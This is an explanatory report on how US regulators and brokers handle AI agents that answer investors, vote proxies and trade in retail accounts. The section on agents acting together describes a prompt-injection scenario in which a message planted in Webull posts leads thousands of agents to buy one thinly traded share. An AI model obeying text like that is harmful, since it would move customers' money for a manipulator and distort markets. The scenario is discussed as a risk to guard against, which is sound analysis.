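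They are harder than they look, because one short conversation can raise all three. Suppose an investor asks what a fund charges, and the agent tells her 0.8% a year, a fact from the documents. She asks whether the fund is any good, and the agent says it has beaten its rivals for five years. This sounds like marketing, and the SEC restricts how advisers advertise past performance. Then she asks whether she should sell her index fund and buy this one. If the agent says yes, it has probably given investment advice.

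A registered adviser that provides the agent is presumably responsible for the agent's advice, as it would be for an employee's. The position is less clear for a software company that built the agent and offers it directly to the public. Proskauer reports that Daly had raised the same issues of marketing, advice and registration in remarks to the American Bar Association in December 2025.

Supervision may be the most difficult of the three, because an agent writes a new answer each time, whereas a compliance officer can approve a brochure once and every investor receives the same text. The firm could test the agent on a few hundred likely questions before launch and sample real conversations afterwards, but it could not review every answer in advance. It could also limit the agent to quoting the documents and have it pass any question that begins "should I" to a person. This would make the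 agent less convenient, but the reduction in complaints would probably outweigh that.

Daly's example is also fairly mild, because a tool that only answers questions is closer to a chatbot than to an agent that moves money. He had addressed the harder case in January 2026, when he discussed proxy votes, which advisers cast for their clients at company meetings. An adviser with large portfolios may face thousands of them a year. Daly told lawyers in New York that advisers could use AI to help, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). This is a clearer line on autonomy than anything in Atkins's speeches. Under Daly's approach, an agent may read the company's papers and recommend a vote against a director's pay, but a person should decide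 whether to cast it.

Advisers have responded to AI cautiously. Daly described comprehensive adoption as "uneven and often tentative", and Tunstall reports that the barrier firms mention most often is the risk of enforcement or litigation. He based this on industry surveys, direct contact with firms and feedback from SEC examiners, but gave no figures. His report suggests that the SEC's general principles may be less clear than their supporters believe. Some of the fear would remain under any rule, however, because clients can sue an adviser whatever the SEC decides.

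As a remedy, Daly invited firms to propose pilot programmes or to ask for staff guidance or a no-action letter, and promised that "every idea will be heard". A published no-action letter has an advantage over a private talk with a FINRA analyst because it can help other firms too. But requesting one takes time and usually a lawyer, and the firm must first describe its plans to its regulator.

Daly's own account of the past gives some reason for doubt, because it suggests that old rules can stay in force without anyone being sure how they apply to a new technology. According to Tunstall, Daly quoted a 2005 speech in which the SEC's general counsel asked whether putting a document on a website counts as delivering it, and whether emails count as correspondence. More than twenty years later, the SEC still had no comprehensive rule on electronic delivery, and Daly spoke of "a lost generation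 of limited progress".

### What examiners look for

The SEC's examiners publish their priorities once a year. These are advisers' closest equivalent to FINRA's oversight report, but they are much less detailed. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) opens with a notice that it is a staff document with no legal force and creates no new obligations. Atkins said that examinations should not be a "gotcha" exercise and that publishing the priorities should help firms prepare, according to Nicholson's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*.

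For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, examiners planned mainly to check whether firms' claims about AI were accurate and whether firms had "adequate policies and procedures to monitor and/or supervise" its use (quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights). Goodwin (2025) advised that firms would have to show that their claims matched their practices. Dechert (2025) interpreted the priorities to mean that the SEC regulates how firms use technology, not the technology itself.

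For the first check, if an adviser's website says that AI monitors every portfolio around the clock, an examiner can ask to see the records and may find that the tool runs once a week. With agents, a firm is just as likely to understate what the AI does. It may accurately tell clients that a portfolio manager reviews every trade, then keep saying so after an agent has started placing small trades by itself.

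The second check relates more closely to supervision, but it does not define "adequate", so a small adviser has much the same difficulty as the six-person brokerage reading FINRA's report.

The priorities for fiscal 2027, published on 23 October 2026, refer to "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier editions referred to artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use the new term for AI, according to Hunter's *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026).

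The SEC's announcement of the priorities includes "super intelligence and other advanced technologies that may affect market operations" among its focus areas, along with compliance, fraud prevention and investor protection. It does not mention AI agents, but the technology wording is broad enough to cover them and almost any other software an adviser might buy.

According to Morrison Foerster, as cited by Hunter, the 2026 priorities stressed what firms said about their own AI, while the 2027 priorities give more weight to how firms protect themselves from other people's AI. Examiners will test whether a firm is ready for phishing emails written by AI and for deepfakes, such as a fake voicemail from the chief executive authorising an urgent payment.

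Examiners can still review an adviser's own agents, because the SEC describes the list as not exhaustive and examiners can look at any part of a firm's compliance. The new emphasis is also indirectly relevant to agents, since a forged message could fool an agent that handles payment requests, just as it could fool an employee.

In October 2026 the SEC replaced its brochure on examinations with a fuller handbook, which covers the process from the first request for information to the deficiency letter, in which staff list the problems they found. Most of it will be familiar to firms that have been examined before, according to WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026). Morrison Foerster writes that a firm generally has two weeks to produce the first set of documents, though it can ask for longer, and about 30 days to answer a deficiency letter. Examiners can also refer what they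 find to the SEC's enforcement staff.

An adviser can find a written policy in two weeks, but that may not be enough time to reconstruct what an agent did with one client's account eighteen months ago, especially if a vendor holds the records and has since changed its product. The adviser can easily test this before an examination by choosing an old trade and asking the vendor for everything it has on it.

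Hunter reports that SEC examiners plan to use AI in examinations to supplement their judgment, and cites lawyers at Proskauer who think examiners with AI "may simply find more". They may need the help, since Bureaucracy Times puts the fall in staff at 18%. Software that can read every trade in an account, rather than a sample, would make an agent's repeated small errors much harder to miss. It would make examinations more frequent only if it also saved a lot of time.

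The handbook's one precise instruction about AI is that SEC staff do not consent to firms using AI notetaking tools in meetings with them. An adviser whose software joins every call automatically will have to switch it off before calls with examiners.

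## Proposals to add or remove duties for AI agents

FINRA and the SEC have mostly written about agents that a firm chooses and runs. In 2026 retail brokerages began to let customers connect their own AI agents, which has led to the most detailed demands for new duties. A brokerage can test an agent before buying it and switch it off later, but it has much less control over an agent that a customer chose and instructed, even though that agent may be placing real orders. Some lawmakers and the SEC's chairman would rather relax certain rules so that firms can experiment.

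### Agents that customers connect to their accounts

Broker connections for AI agents barely existed in mid-2025. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that ten retail brokers and trading platforms connected agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026. TradeStation was the first US broker to do so, in January. By November, seven of 14 brokers had an official connection for US customers, according to *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026). Robinhood alone has 27.4 million funded customers who could use an agent, though that figure doesn't measure how many do.

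Most of the connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, released in late 2024. A broker builds one MCP server that any compatible AI app can use. The customer gives her app the server's web address, logs in on the broker's own screen and approves the connection, so her password never reaches the AI company. The server gives the agent a list of tools. An early version of the list, in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, had ten tools, including ones to look up a share price, simulate an order, place it and cancel it. When the agent picks a tool, the server runs it and returns the result.

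A broker can therefore limit an agent by withholding certain tools. Inskip found that none of the seven brokers' trading connections lets an agent withdraw money. However, Public has a separate product in which agents run a strategy unattended, and its disclosure lists money transfers among the actions those agents can take.

Blocking withdrawals does not prevent all theft. Almazora reports that criminals increasingly use logins stolen from representatives to push up the share prices of small companies. A thief who already owns such shares can profit by using other people's accounts to buy more, and the only money that has to leave those accounts is the payment for the shares.

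The seven brokers differ most on who sends the order, as Inskip describes:

| Broker | Who sends the order | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | The customer, unless she qualifies for Autonomous Trading | Autonomous agents trade only in a separate section of the account that holds cash she has moved there |
| Webull | The customer, on the server Webull runs; the agent, on software she runs herself | Caps on order size, a list of permitted shares and a read-only mode |
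| Robinhood | The agent, unless she turns on approvals | The agent trades only in its own account; no cap on order size |
| Public | The agent | Optional separate account; no cap she can set |
| tastytrade | The agent, after a trial run of the same order | $50,000 default cap on the buying power an order uses; read-only mode |
| Moomoo | Either, as she chooses | No separate account for the agent |
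| TradeStation | The customer confirms each order | The account's existing trading permissions; no published caps |

Some of these checks are weaker than they sound. At tastytrade, an agent must first simulate an order and obtain a token that is valid for 60 seconds and only for that order. This prevents an agent from simulating a purchase of one share and then buying a thousand. But the agent requests and uses the token itself, and tastytrade says the token is not human approval.

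Brokers' rules on customer approval also change quickly. Interactive Brokers promised in an earlier page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, that "[i]nstructions never become orders automatically." In October 2026 the firm launched Autonomous Trading, which does turn instructions into orders automatically. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, a customer qualifies by making at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks and approving each one herself. Ten trades in a calm market will teach her how the product works, but not much about how her agent will behave when the market falls 5% in a morning. Webull, by contrast, began in September to require the customer's confirmation for each order on its own server.

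A customer can also bypass the official connection by logging in to her brokerage account and letting an AI agent that can operate a web browser click through the site. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", give it full control of the account without limits. This warning contradicts the limits the firm advertises on the same page, so it presumably applies only to agents that use the customer's own login. The limits in the table would not restrict those agents.

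### The Foster-Sherman letter

On 23 June 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman and five other House Democrats wrote to Atkins at the SEC about AI agents that trade for retail investors. They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. The letter does not propose a rule, but it identifies the gaps that supporters of new duties want to close (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

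#### Does the broker keep its duties?

The lawmakers asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of its obligations. Existing law answers part of this question. A broker must still try to get the best reasonably available price for an order and keep a record of it, whoever or whatever sent it. But the duty to put a retail customer's interest first applies when the broker recommends something. If the customer's own agent picks a share, the broker has arguably recommended nothing, just as if the customer had found the share in a newspaper.

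The best argument for new duties is that a customer could receive personal investment advice every day from software that reads her account, while nobody owes her the duty that normally comes with such advice. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) concluded that the existing framework "squarely applies" to agents, but it discussed registered firms that use AI to produce recommendations. It is much less clear how the framework applies when the customer supplies the AI.

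Robinhood Agents, announced in September 2026, run inside Robinhood's app on an outside company's model, which the customer chooses. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises an agent that comes ready to scan the market, review a portfolio and trade. The same page states that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents that customers authorise. It is unclear whether this disclaimer covers agents that Robinhood packages itself. A broker that provides more of the product has a weaker argument that the customer brought the agent.

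#### When must an agent or its developer register?

The lawmakers asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser, and whether it would have to act in the user's best interest. An experiment by Inskip shows how an agent's faulty reasoning could leave a user with less money. Inskip told Claude that an oil fund would reach $140 within two weeks, and asked it to choose an expiry date and draft an options trade. Claude chose the later of two dates, partly because it gave "an extra week of time for the same cost". That reasoning was backwards, because if the fund had hit the target just before the earlier date, the later trade would have been worth about $6.30 a share, compared with $8.30 for the earlier one, or $200 less on a standard contract of 100 shares.

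A person who gave such advice for a living would normally have to register or work for a registered firm. The developer of a general AI model can argue that it is not in the business of advising on securities, because its customers pay for a tool that also writes code and plans holidays. It could also compare itself to publishers of general market commentary, which the law exempts, but that comparison is weak for an agent that reads a customer's balances before it answers, and weaker still for one that then places the trade.

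SEC staff can settle a registration question without writing a rule. In April 2026, they said that providers of certain websites and apps for trading crypto securities need not register as broker-dealers if they meet specified conditions, according to Baker Botts' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration*. These tools convert a trade the user has already specified into commands a blockchain can process. An AI agent that decides what to buy makes a choice those tools leave to the user, so its developer could not easily rely on the same reasoning. The staff could still publish a similar statement for agents, and even a strict one would help developers more than no answer.

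#### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose a customer tells her agent to "sell half of my bank shares". She owns shares in four banks, and the agent sells all her shares in two of them instead of half her shares in each. The shares it sold then rise in price, leaving her $4,000 worse off. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all the risk of orders her agent places, and the firm is not responsible for losses from the agent's decisions. The lawmakers noted that the AI developer operates largely outside securities regulation. The customer would probably bear the loss unless she could prove a fault in the broker's systems, such as an order it executed twice.

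Atkins has said that firms are accountable for what their AI tools do. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), points out that this is hard to apply when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects the two, because it is unclear who has deployed the tool. This seems right, and it limits Atkins's principle. A regulator could divide responsibility by what each party controls. The broker would answer for its server and its limits, the developer for defects in the agent, and the customer for her instructions. Even then, the parties could argue for a long time about whether "half of my bank shares" was a bad instruction or the agent misread it.

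#### Limits, data and agents that act together

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards, including limits on funding and order size, approval of trades, transaction logs and a process for disputes. Brokers already offer many of these, but not consistently. Webull's local software has a default limit of $10,000 per order, while Robinhood and Public offer no such cap. A rule requiring every broker to let customers set a cap on order size would be short and would not need to mention AI.

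The lawmakers also asked which rules govern what AI developers do with customers' information. Robinhood warns that data sent to an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under the provider's terms. An agent connected to Robinhood can trade only in its own account but can read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers and order history, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A customer who puts $500 in an agent's account to limit her losses may not realise that the agent can also read her $300,000 retirement account. Webull instead lets customers choose which accounts and types of information the agent can use.

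The lawmakers' remaining concerns about the technology involved many agents acting together. Agents with similar training may make the same trades at the same time and amplify a market fall. Chmiel reports that nine of the ten launches named Claude, which supports the concern, although customers can usually choose other models and will give the same model different instructions. Prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text it reads, could more directly cause many agents to make the same trade. Webull's server lets an agent read other customers' posts about a share, so someone could post a message designed to make agents buy it. If 2,000 agents each spent $500 on a company whose shares normally trade $200,000 a day, they would order $1 million worth, five times the usual daily volume, and every order would be far below a $10,000 cap. Webull customers would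 still have to confirm each purchase, so the attack would have to fool them as well.

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had consulted the brokers and AI firms before agentic trading began, whether it had formally approved any of that trading, whether it had studied whether generative models can comply with securities law at all, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest.

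The deadline passed, and on 13 August elmerdata.ai reported finding no public answer. It noted that such a letter is a request the SEC can ignore. All the signatories belong to the minority party in the House, so they cannot call a hearing to demand a reply.

### Senator Warner's question

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked Atkins about agents at the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) hearing on 12 February. According to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* (2026), he asked whether the SEC believed banks and broker-dealers had proper guardrails to stop autonomous tools from doing something illegal. He added that there was interest in both parties in helping.

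Atkins said he shared the concern, but that "people are still experimenting" and it was probably too early to tell what was happening at broker-dealers. He added that the SEC's chief AI officer was looking at tools for the agency's own work, which did not answer Warner's question. TradeStation had opened customers' accounts to agents the month before, and Robinhood and Interactive Brokers followed within four months.

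In June Warner wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, urging the Treasury to bring a wide range of people together to clarify how financial firms may use agents, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand* (2026). He argued that a lack of clarity "stifles innovation", the same harm that opponents of new rules blame on regulation. Both arguments can be right, because a broker may hold back a good product if it does not know whether it is responsible for customers' agents or if it has to comply with a badly written rule.

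### More specific expectations abroad

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has gone further than either US regulator on human review. In a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models, it classed using a model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. For such uses, it expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. It also expects the firm to test how the model responds to differently worded prompts and to tell clients they are dealing with AI. On access, the SFC asks firms to guard against attacks on the model and leaks of client data. Its expectations on records mainly concern testing and monitoring the model, which would not by themselves produce a log of an agent's actions.

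The circular clearly calls for a check before output reaches the client, but this would make the question-answering tool that the SEC's Brian Daly imagined much less useful, because an investor who asked whether to buy a fund would have to wait for an employee to read the answer. The circular also concerns models that firms use in their own services, so it probably does not cover an agent that a customer chose. A circular is not legislation, but the SFC can consider a firm's failure to follow one when it judges whether the firm is fit to hold a licence, so few firms would treat it as optional.

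In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management that expressly cover agents. A financial institution would keep an inventory of its uses of AI and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Higher-rated uses would need stronger controls, including on human oversight, testing and security. This approach sensibly treats an agent that drafts meeting notes differently from one that sends money, but the firm does the rating and has an incentive to rate its own agents as low-risk. An examiner could learn from the inventory which agents a firm has, but not what those agents have done. MAS guidelines do not carry legal penalties, but MAS considers how well an institution observes them when it assesses the institution's risk.

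The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen not to write rules specifically for AI. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime, which makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm's business. Neither prescribes a human check, a limit on an agent's access or a log of its actions, so firms have to work out from these general rules what controls they need, as in the US. A UK broker's duties are vaguer than those of a Hong Kong broker, but it has less room to treat them as advice because the rules are binding.

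None of this settles who is responsible for a customer's own agent. Chmiel wrote in June 2026 that no regulator anywhere had written rules specifically for AI agents that trade in retail accounts. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance was due to report that summer.

### The case for fewer duties

People who oppose new rules can point to how quickly brokers have improved their own controls. All seven brokers changed their products between the end of July and the start of November 2026, according to Inskip. In that time Webull added confirmation of each order on its server, Robinhood began to roll out trade approvals, and Public introduced separate accounts for agents. No rule required these changes. A rule drafted in July would have been out of date by November, and brokers might have spent the autumn complying with it instead of building better controls.

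A rule could also have blocked a reasonable design. If the SEC had required customers to approve every order, Interactive Brokers could not have offered Autonomous Trading, which limits an agent to cash the customer has set aside and excludes borrowing, short selling and penny stocks. For some customers, those limits may be safer than approving orders they no longer read. But competition does not always favour stronger controls, which weakens the argument against a rule. Robinhood's agents could at first only buy shares and sell those they held. They can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, and approvals are still off by default for outside agents.

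Strict duties might also push customers towards riskier tools. Charles Schwab has no official MCP server, but hobbyists have built their own using its API, and Schwab has not approved any of them. At launch, Robinhood (2026) promoted its service as direct access without the "workarounds or unofficial APIs" that customers use elsewhere. If offering an official connection made a broker liable for everything an agent did, brokers might close these connections, and some customers would give their passwords to a browser agent instead. This is a strong argument against making brokers fully liable, but a much weaker one against requiring order caps, which cost very little to add.

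In his May speech, Atkins said a regulator that is too slow or too rigid can, through cost and uncertainty, "suffocate the spark" it was meant to protect. At the February hearing, he described an "innovation exemption" that would let entrepreneurs try products in a limited setting for a fixed time.

A Senate bill from Republicans Mike Rounds and Thom Tillis and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Andy Kim would direct federal financial regulators to set up AI innovation labs. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would cover the SEC and six other agencies, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Creates AI Task Force*. The bill's text, as quoted by FedScoop, would allow firms to test AI projects "without unnecessary or unduly burdensome regulation or expectation of enforcement actions." Atkins said in February that he had not reviewed the bill but supported its premise.

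A lab could produce evidence that nobody has yet. For instance, a broker might let 5,000 volunteers connect agents for six months, with at most $1,000 each, and report every order the customer did not intend. The SEC would learn how often agents make such errors, with no more than $5 million at risk. But the benefit depends on publishing the results and compensating volunteers for errors. Otherwise, the broker would get relief from enforcement while customers bore the losses and other firms learned nothing. A lab for regulated firms might also have little influence over AI developers, whose models make the decisions.

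FINRA could also lighten these duties. In Regulatory Notice 25-07 (2025), it asked how it should modernise its rules, including those on supervision and record-keeping, for the way firms now work. If an agent proposes 300 small account corrections a day and a principal spends two minutes on each, the reviews take ten hours. The firm could reasonably ask to review the riskiest 30 closely and sample the rest. Rule 3110 already allows risk-based review of transactions, so in this case firms may have less need for a new rule than for confirmation that the existing one extends to agents. Keeping fewer records is harder to justify while so little is known about how agents fail, because a firm cannot go back and log a decision it did not record.

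### How fast the harm would come

Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who want new duties expect agents to harm investors before regulators have worked out how the general rules apply. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that once an AI assistant can execute trades, questions of responsibility and supervision are no longer theoretical. Opponents of new duties expect problems to appear gradually, so that firms can fix them and regulators can punish firms that do not.

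The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of accidents. If an agent misreads an instruction and costs a customer $4,000, general rules can work fairly well. The customer can complain, an arbitrator can review the records, and the broker or the developer can compensate her if the law makes one of them responsible. If the agent is confined to a separate cash account, it also cannot lose more than she put there.

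General rules work much less well if thousands of agents respond to the same planted message within minutes. Customers who notice may not be able to stop every trade. At Interactive Brokers, for example, cutting off an agent does not automatically cancel orders it has already placed. An examination two years later could establish what went wrong, but whoever planted the message would already have sold their shares. Preventing this harm requires limits that are already in place, such as a cap on how much all connected agents together can order in one thinly traded share.

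There is little evidence yet on which kind of harm will be more common. Foster and Sherman did not cite a case of a customer losing money because of an agent, and the brokers' customer totals don't show how many people have connected one. The SEC or FINRA could find out fairly easily by asking the seven brokers how many accounts have an agent, how many orders those agents place, and how many customers have complained.

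## Whether the guidance binds firms

A brokerage that lets an AI agent send payments is ignoring FINRA's latest advice but, as FINRA itself has written, is not necessarily breaking a rule. Several law firms still tell clients to prepare as if examiners will expect them to follow the advice. FINRA cannot punish a firm merely for ignoring the advice, but the firm may then struggle to prove that it obeyed the underlying rule.

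### What FINRA disclaims and what lawyers advise

Ruppert ended his January 2026 post on agents with a disclaimer that it "does not create new legal or regulatory requirements" or reinterpret existing ones, and that it does not relieve firms of any existing obligations. FINRA used almost the same words in its December 2025 oversight report. It also warned that the report is not a complete list of what it will examine, so a firm could adopt every suggestion and still fail an examination.

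Lawyers read that report very differently. LGWM Law's *FINRA Releases 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* accepts the disclaimer and calls the report an informative resource. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI*, writes that firms "should implement regular testing" of their tools, where FINRA wrote that they "may want to consider" it. Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* tells firms to treat the report as "a preview of the questions examiners will be asking".

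The strictest version of the guidance is in Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025). It states that firms "must preserve the underlying telemetry", meaning the system's detailed record of its own steps, and should treat these logs as records that SEC rules require them to keep. FINRA only warned that an agent's reasoning can be hard to trace, and listed prompt and output logs among the things a firm might store.

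Lawyers have good reason to recommend more than the rules may require. A client may be fined if they recommend too little, and the client, not the lawyer, pays for any log it didn't need. Their advice may still be sensible, but the word "must" in a client alert is weak evidence of what FINRA can enforce.

### What a firm risks by ignoring each kind of text

| Text | Example | What can follow if a firm ignores it |
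|---|---|---|
| Statute or rule | Rule 3110 for brokers, Rule 206(4)-7 for advisers | A charge of breaking it, which can lead to a fine, a suspension or expulsion from the industry |
| Formal notice | FINRA's 2024 notice on generative AI | No charge for ignoring the notice itself, but FINRA can rely on it to explain what an existing rule means |
| Oversight report or examination priorities | FINRA's December 2025 report | No charge, but examiners may ask about the same subjects |
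| Blog post or speech | Ruppert's post, Atkins's speeches | No charge; the text mainly shows what one official thinks |

When FINRA brings a case, its complaint must specify the conduct and the rules or statutes that the firm allegedly broke, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2015 FINRA Enforcement Actions* (2016). FINRA therefore can't charge a firm with violating an oversight report, which is neither a rule nor a statute.

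It is harder to say whether notices bind firms, and one firm won a court case over a notice. *General Bond & Share Co. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, decided by the Tenth Circuit in 1994, involved a one-man dealer in Denver. The firm had taken $25,750 from about 45 companies for listing itself as a market maker in their shares (a dealer that regularly buys and sells them). FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had warned members in a 1975 notice that such payments might be illegal. The NASD expelled the firm, partly for breaking a general rule on "just and equitable principles of trade".

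The court held that the NASD's reading of that general rule amounted to a rule change, which the NASD should have submitted to the SEC for approval before enforcing. This part of the case therefore failed, even though NASD staff had told the owner directly that the payments were prohibited and he had promised to stop.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the current test is mainly whether an existing rule "reasonably and fairly" implies the interpretation. Rule 3110 surely implies that a firm must have some way to find out what its agent did for customers, since it could not supervise the work otherwise. It is much less clear that the rule implies a ban on agents having access to a payment system. If FINRA charged a firm for that access alone, the firm could plausibly argue that FINRA had invented a rule. FINRA would have a stronger case if it charged the firm with lacking a reasonable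 check on the payments.

FINRA has previously used both guidance and a binding rule to address trading algorithms. In 2015 it published *Equity Trading Initiatives*, a notice of guidance on how to supervise them, and its web page *Algorithmic Trading* describes practices that firms "can employ". But to require the people who design these algorithms to register, FINRA asked for comments on a proposal and then obtained the SEC's approval, which it announced in June 2016. FINRA issued both the guidance and the registration requirement in "Regulatory Notices", so a compliance officer cannot tell from the label alone whether a notice contains a binding rule.

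Asking FINRA also gives a firm little certainty. According to FINRA's *Interpretive Questions*, staff give written answers only as guidance, and the process is not meant for firms seeking a promise of no enforcement action. SEC staff do offer that kind of promise in no-action letters.

Whether SEC staff guidance counts as a rule can be disputed. In 2022 SEC staff issued a bulletin on how to account for crypto assets without going through the rulemaking process. As Senator Cynthia Lummis told the Senate, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in 2023 that the bulletin was a rule and that the SEC should have submitted it to Congress. The decision did not address whether a firm could be punished for ignoring the bulletin, but it may give SEC staff a reason to keep any advice on AI agents general.

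### How advice gains force in an examination

Suppose an advisory firm charges its clients 0.9% a year and uses an agent to answer their questions about fees. The agent finds an old price list in the firm's files and tells 400 clients that they pay 0.6%. A client with $300,000 expects to pay $1,800 a year but is charged $2,700. If the average account is that size, the 400 clients will together pay $360,000 a year more than the agent told them.

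An SEC examiner may ask who approved an AI agent, how the firm tested it and who checked its emails. One firm might produce an approval form its operations manager signed in March, the results of 50 test questions about fees, a note showing that an employee who sampled the emails each Friday found an error in the first week, and the corrections it sent to clients. Another might have only the vendor's invoice and brochure.

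Both firms gave clients the same wrong figure, and either could face a charge over the false statement. The second firm also has a problem under Rule 206(4)-7, even if it refunds every client, because it cannot show that it had a policy covering the agent or that anyone carried it out. FINRA could make the equivalent finding against a broker-dealer under Rule 3110. Neither the SEC nor FINRA would need to cite the guidance to make these findings.

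The guidance would still matter in a dispute over whether a firm had acted reasonably. FINRA had publicly listed approval, testing and human review as steps to consider, so a brokerage could not easily claim that nobody had thought of them. An adviser could point out that FINRA's reports are not addressed to it, but an examiner could still conclude from common sense that the adviser should have considered the same steps.

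An examiner could reasonably call a firm's documented test inadequate if all 50 questions used the current price list while half the clients were on older ones. A firm with no prompt log might still satisfy the examiner if its email archive shows every message and an employee approved each one. The rule allows this, although a firm that departs from the published suggestions will probably have to explain more.

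Many firms would be closer to the second example. In *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, Shaw (2026) reports that firms use AI more than ever, but few have adopted clear policies on human oversight of it.

### What enforcement shows so far

As of early December 2026, neither FINRA nor the SEC appears to have brought a public case centered on how a firm supervised an AI agent. This is weak evidence that regulators are satisfied, because agents only began to be used in practice around the start of the year, and investigations often take longer than that.

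Cases about older software are more informative. In one, a firm's surveillance system produced nearly 150,000 alerts about possible market manipulation, and the firm closed most of them without investigation, often in bulk. Its written procedures did not explain how to document a review or when to involve a supervisor. The firm agreed to a $1 million fine, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*. If an AI agent had closed the alerts, FINRA could have brought the same charge under Rule 3110.

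In the other case, a technology change led a firm's order algorithms to send 635 orders at prices far from the best available. The firm paid $100,000 for breaches of Rule 3110 and an SEC rule on firms' access to markets. The commentary in FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Mismanaging Order Algorithms* suggests that adequate testing would probably have prevented the case. FINRA has no separate rule on how to test algorithms, but it still sanctioned the firm over a fault that testing should catch. The SEC has also penalised firms over conventional software and models, including the trading firm Knight Capital in 2013 and the hedge fund manager Two Sigma in 2025.

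Both FINRA cases settled, as most do. A firm that settles gives up the chance to argue, as General Bond did, that the regulator has stretched a rule. For a small brokerage, paying a fine may be cheaper than years of hearings and appeals, so the legal limits on guidance protect it less in practice than in theory.

The best-known SEC cases about AI at advisers concern advertising. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that Delphia had claimed for several years to use AI and its clients' data to choose investments, when it had no such capability. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The cases show that an adviser must not claim AI capabilities it lacks, which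 was already clear from the law on false statements. They give no guidance to an adviser that describes a real agent honestly but is unsure how much to test it or which systems it may access.

### What fewer SEC cases change

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, a fall of 40% in two years, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC (2026) counts 113 of the 348 as follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar or suspend people after an earlier conviction or court order. The other 235 were standalone actions.

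The SEC's leaders want to concentrate on fraud and serious harm to investors. In a statement on its enforcement results, quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC described this as a deliberate change and criticised the previous commission's many record-keeping cases. An adviser that charged clients the wrong fee by mistake and refunded them is therefore more likely to get a deficiency letter than a fine, even if it kept few records on the agent.

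Even so, the compliance rule still has force. WilmerHale notes that the SEC still brings cases under rules on customers' privacy, custody of their assets and brokers' recommendations. Advisers also made up a large part of the 2026 caseload, partly because of two sweeps over allegedly misleading Forms ADV, the documents in which advisers describe their business to clients and the SEC. An adviser whose form is out of date about what its AI agent does could face the same allegation, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone.

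The legal risk may also outlast the current priorities. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* says that most SEC actions have a time limit of five years or more, and that later leaders could be more aggressive. An agent's action in December 2026 could still lead to an SEC case in late 2031, nearly three years after the next president takes office.

Broker-dealers have less reason to relax, because FINRA examines all of them and brings its own cases. Sullivan (2026) makes this argument in the title of *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*. Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC’s “Back to Basics” Era*, warns brokers that the SEC's new approach doesn't mean regulators' concerns have changed.

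FINRA may, however, change how it enforces its rules. It appears open to outside recommendations that could make its process more transparent and help firms earn credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. Cooperation credit would reward a brokerage that reported its AI agent's mistake before an examiner found it. More transparent settlements could also help other firms if they explained which control was missing and why the existing ones were not enough.

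### What would settle the question

A contested case would give the most authoritative answer. If FINRA charged a firm under Rule 3110 for giving its agent unrestricted access to customers' accounts, and the firm fought the charge, a hearing panel and eventually a court could decide whether the rule implies a limit on such access. But this would be slow. General Bond took the last of its disputed payments in January 1991, and the court ruled in 1994. An agent on the market today will probably be obsolete after a similar wait.

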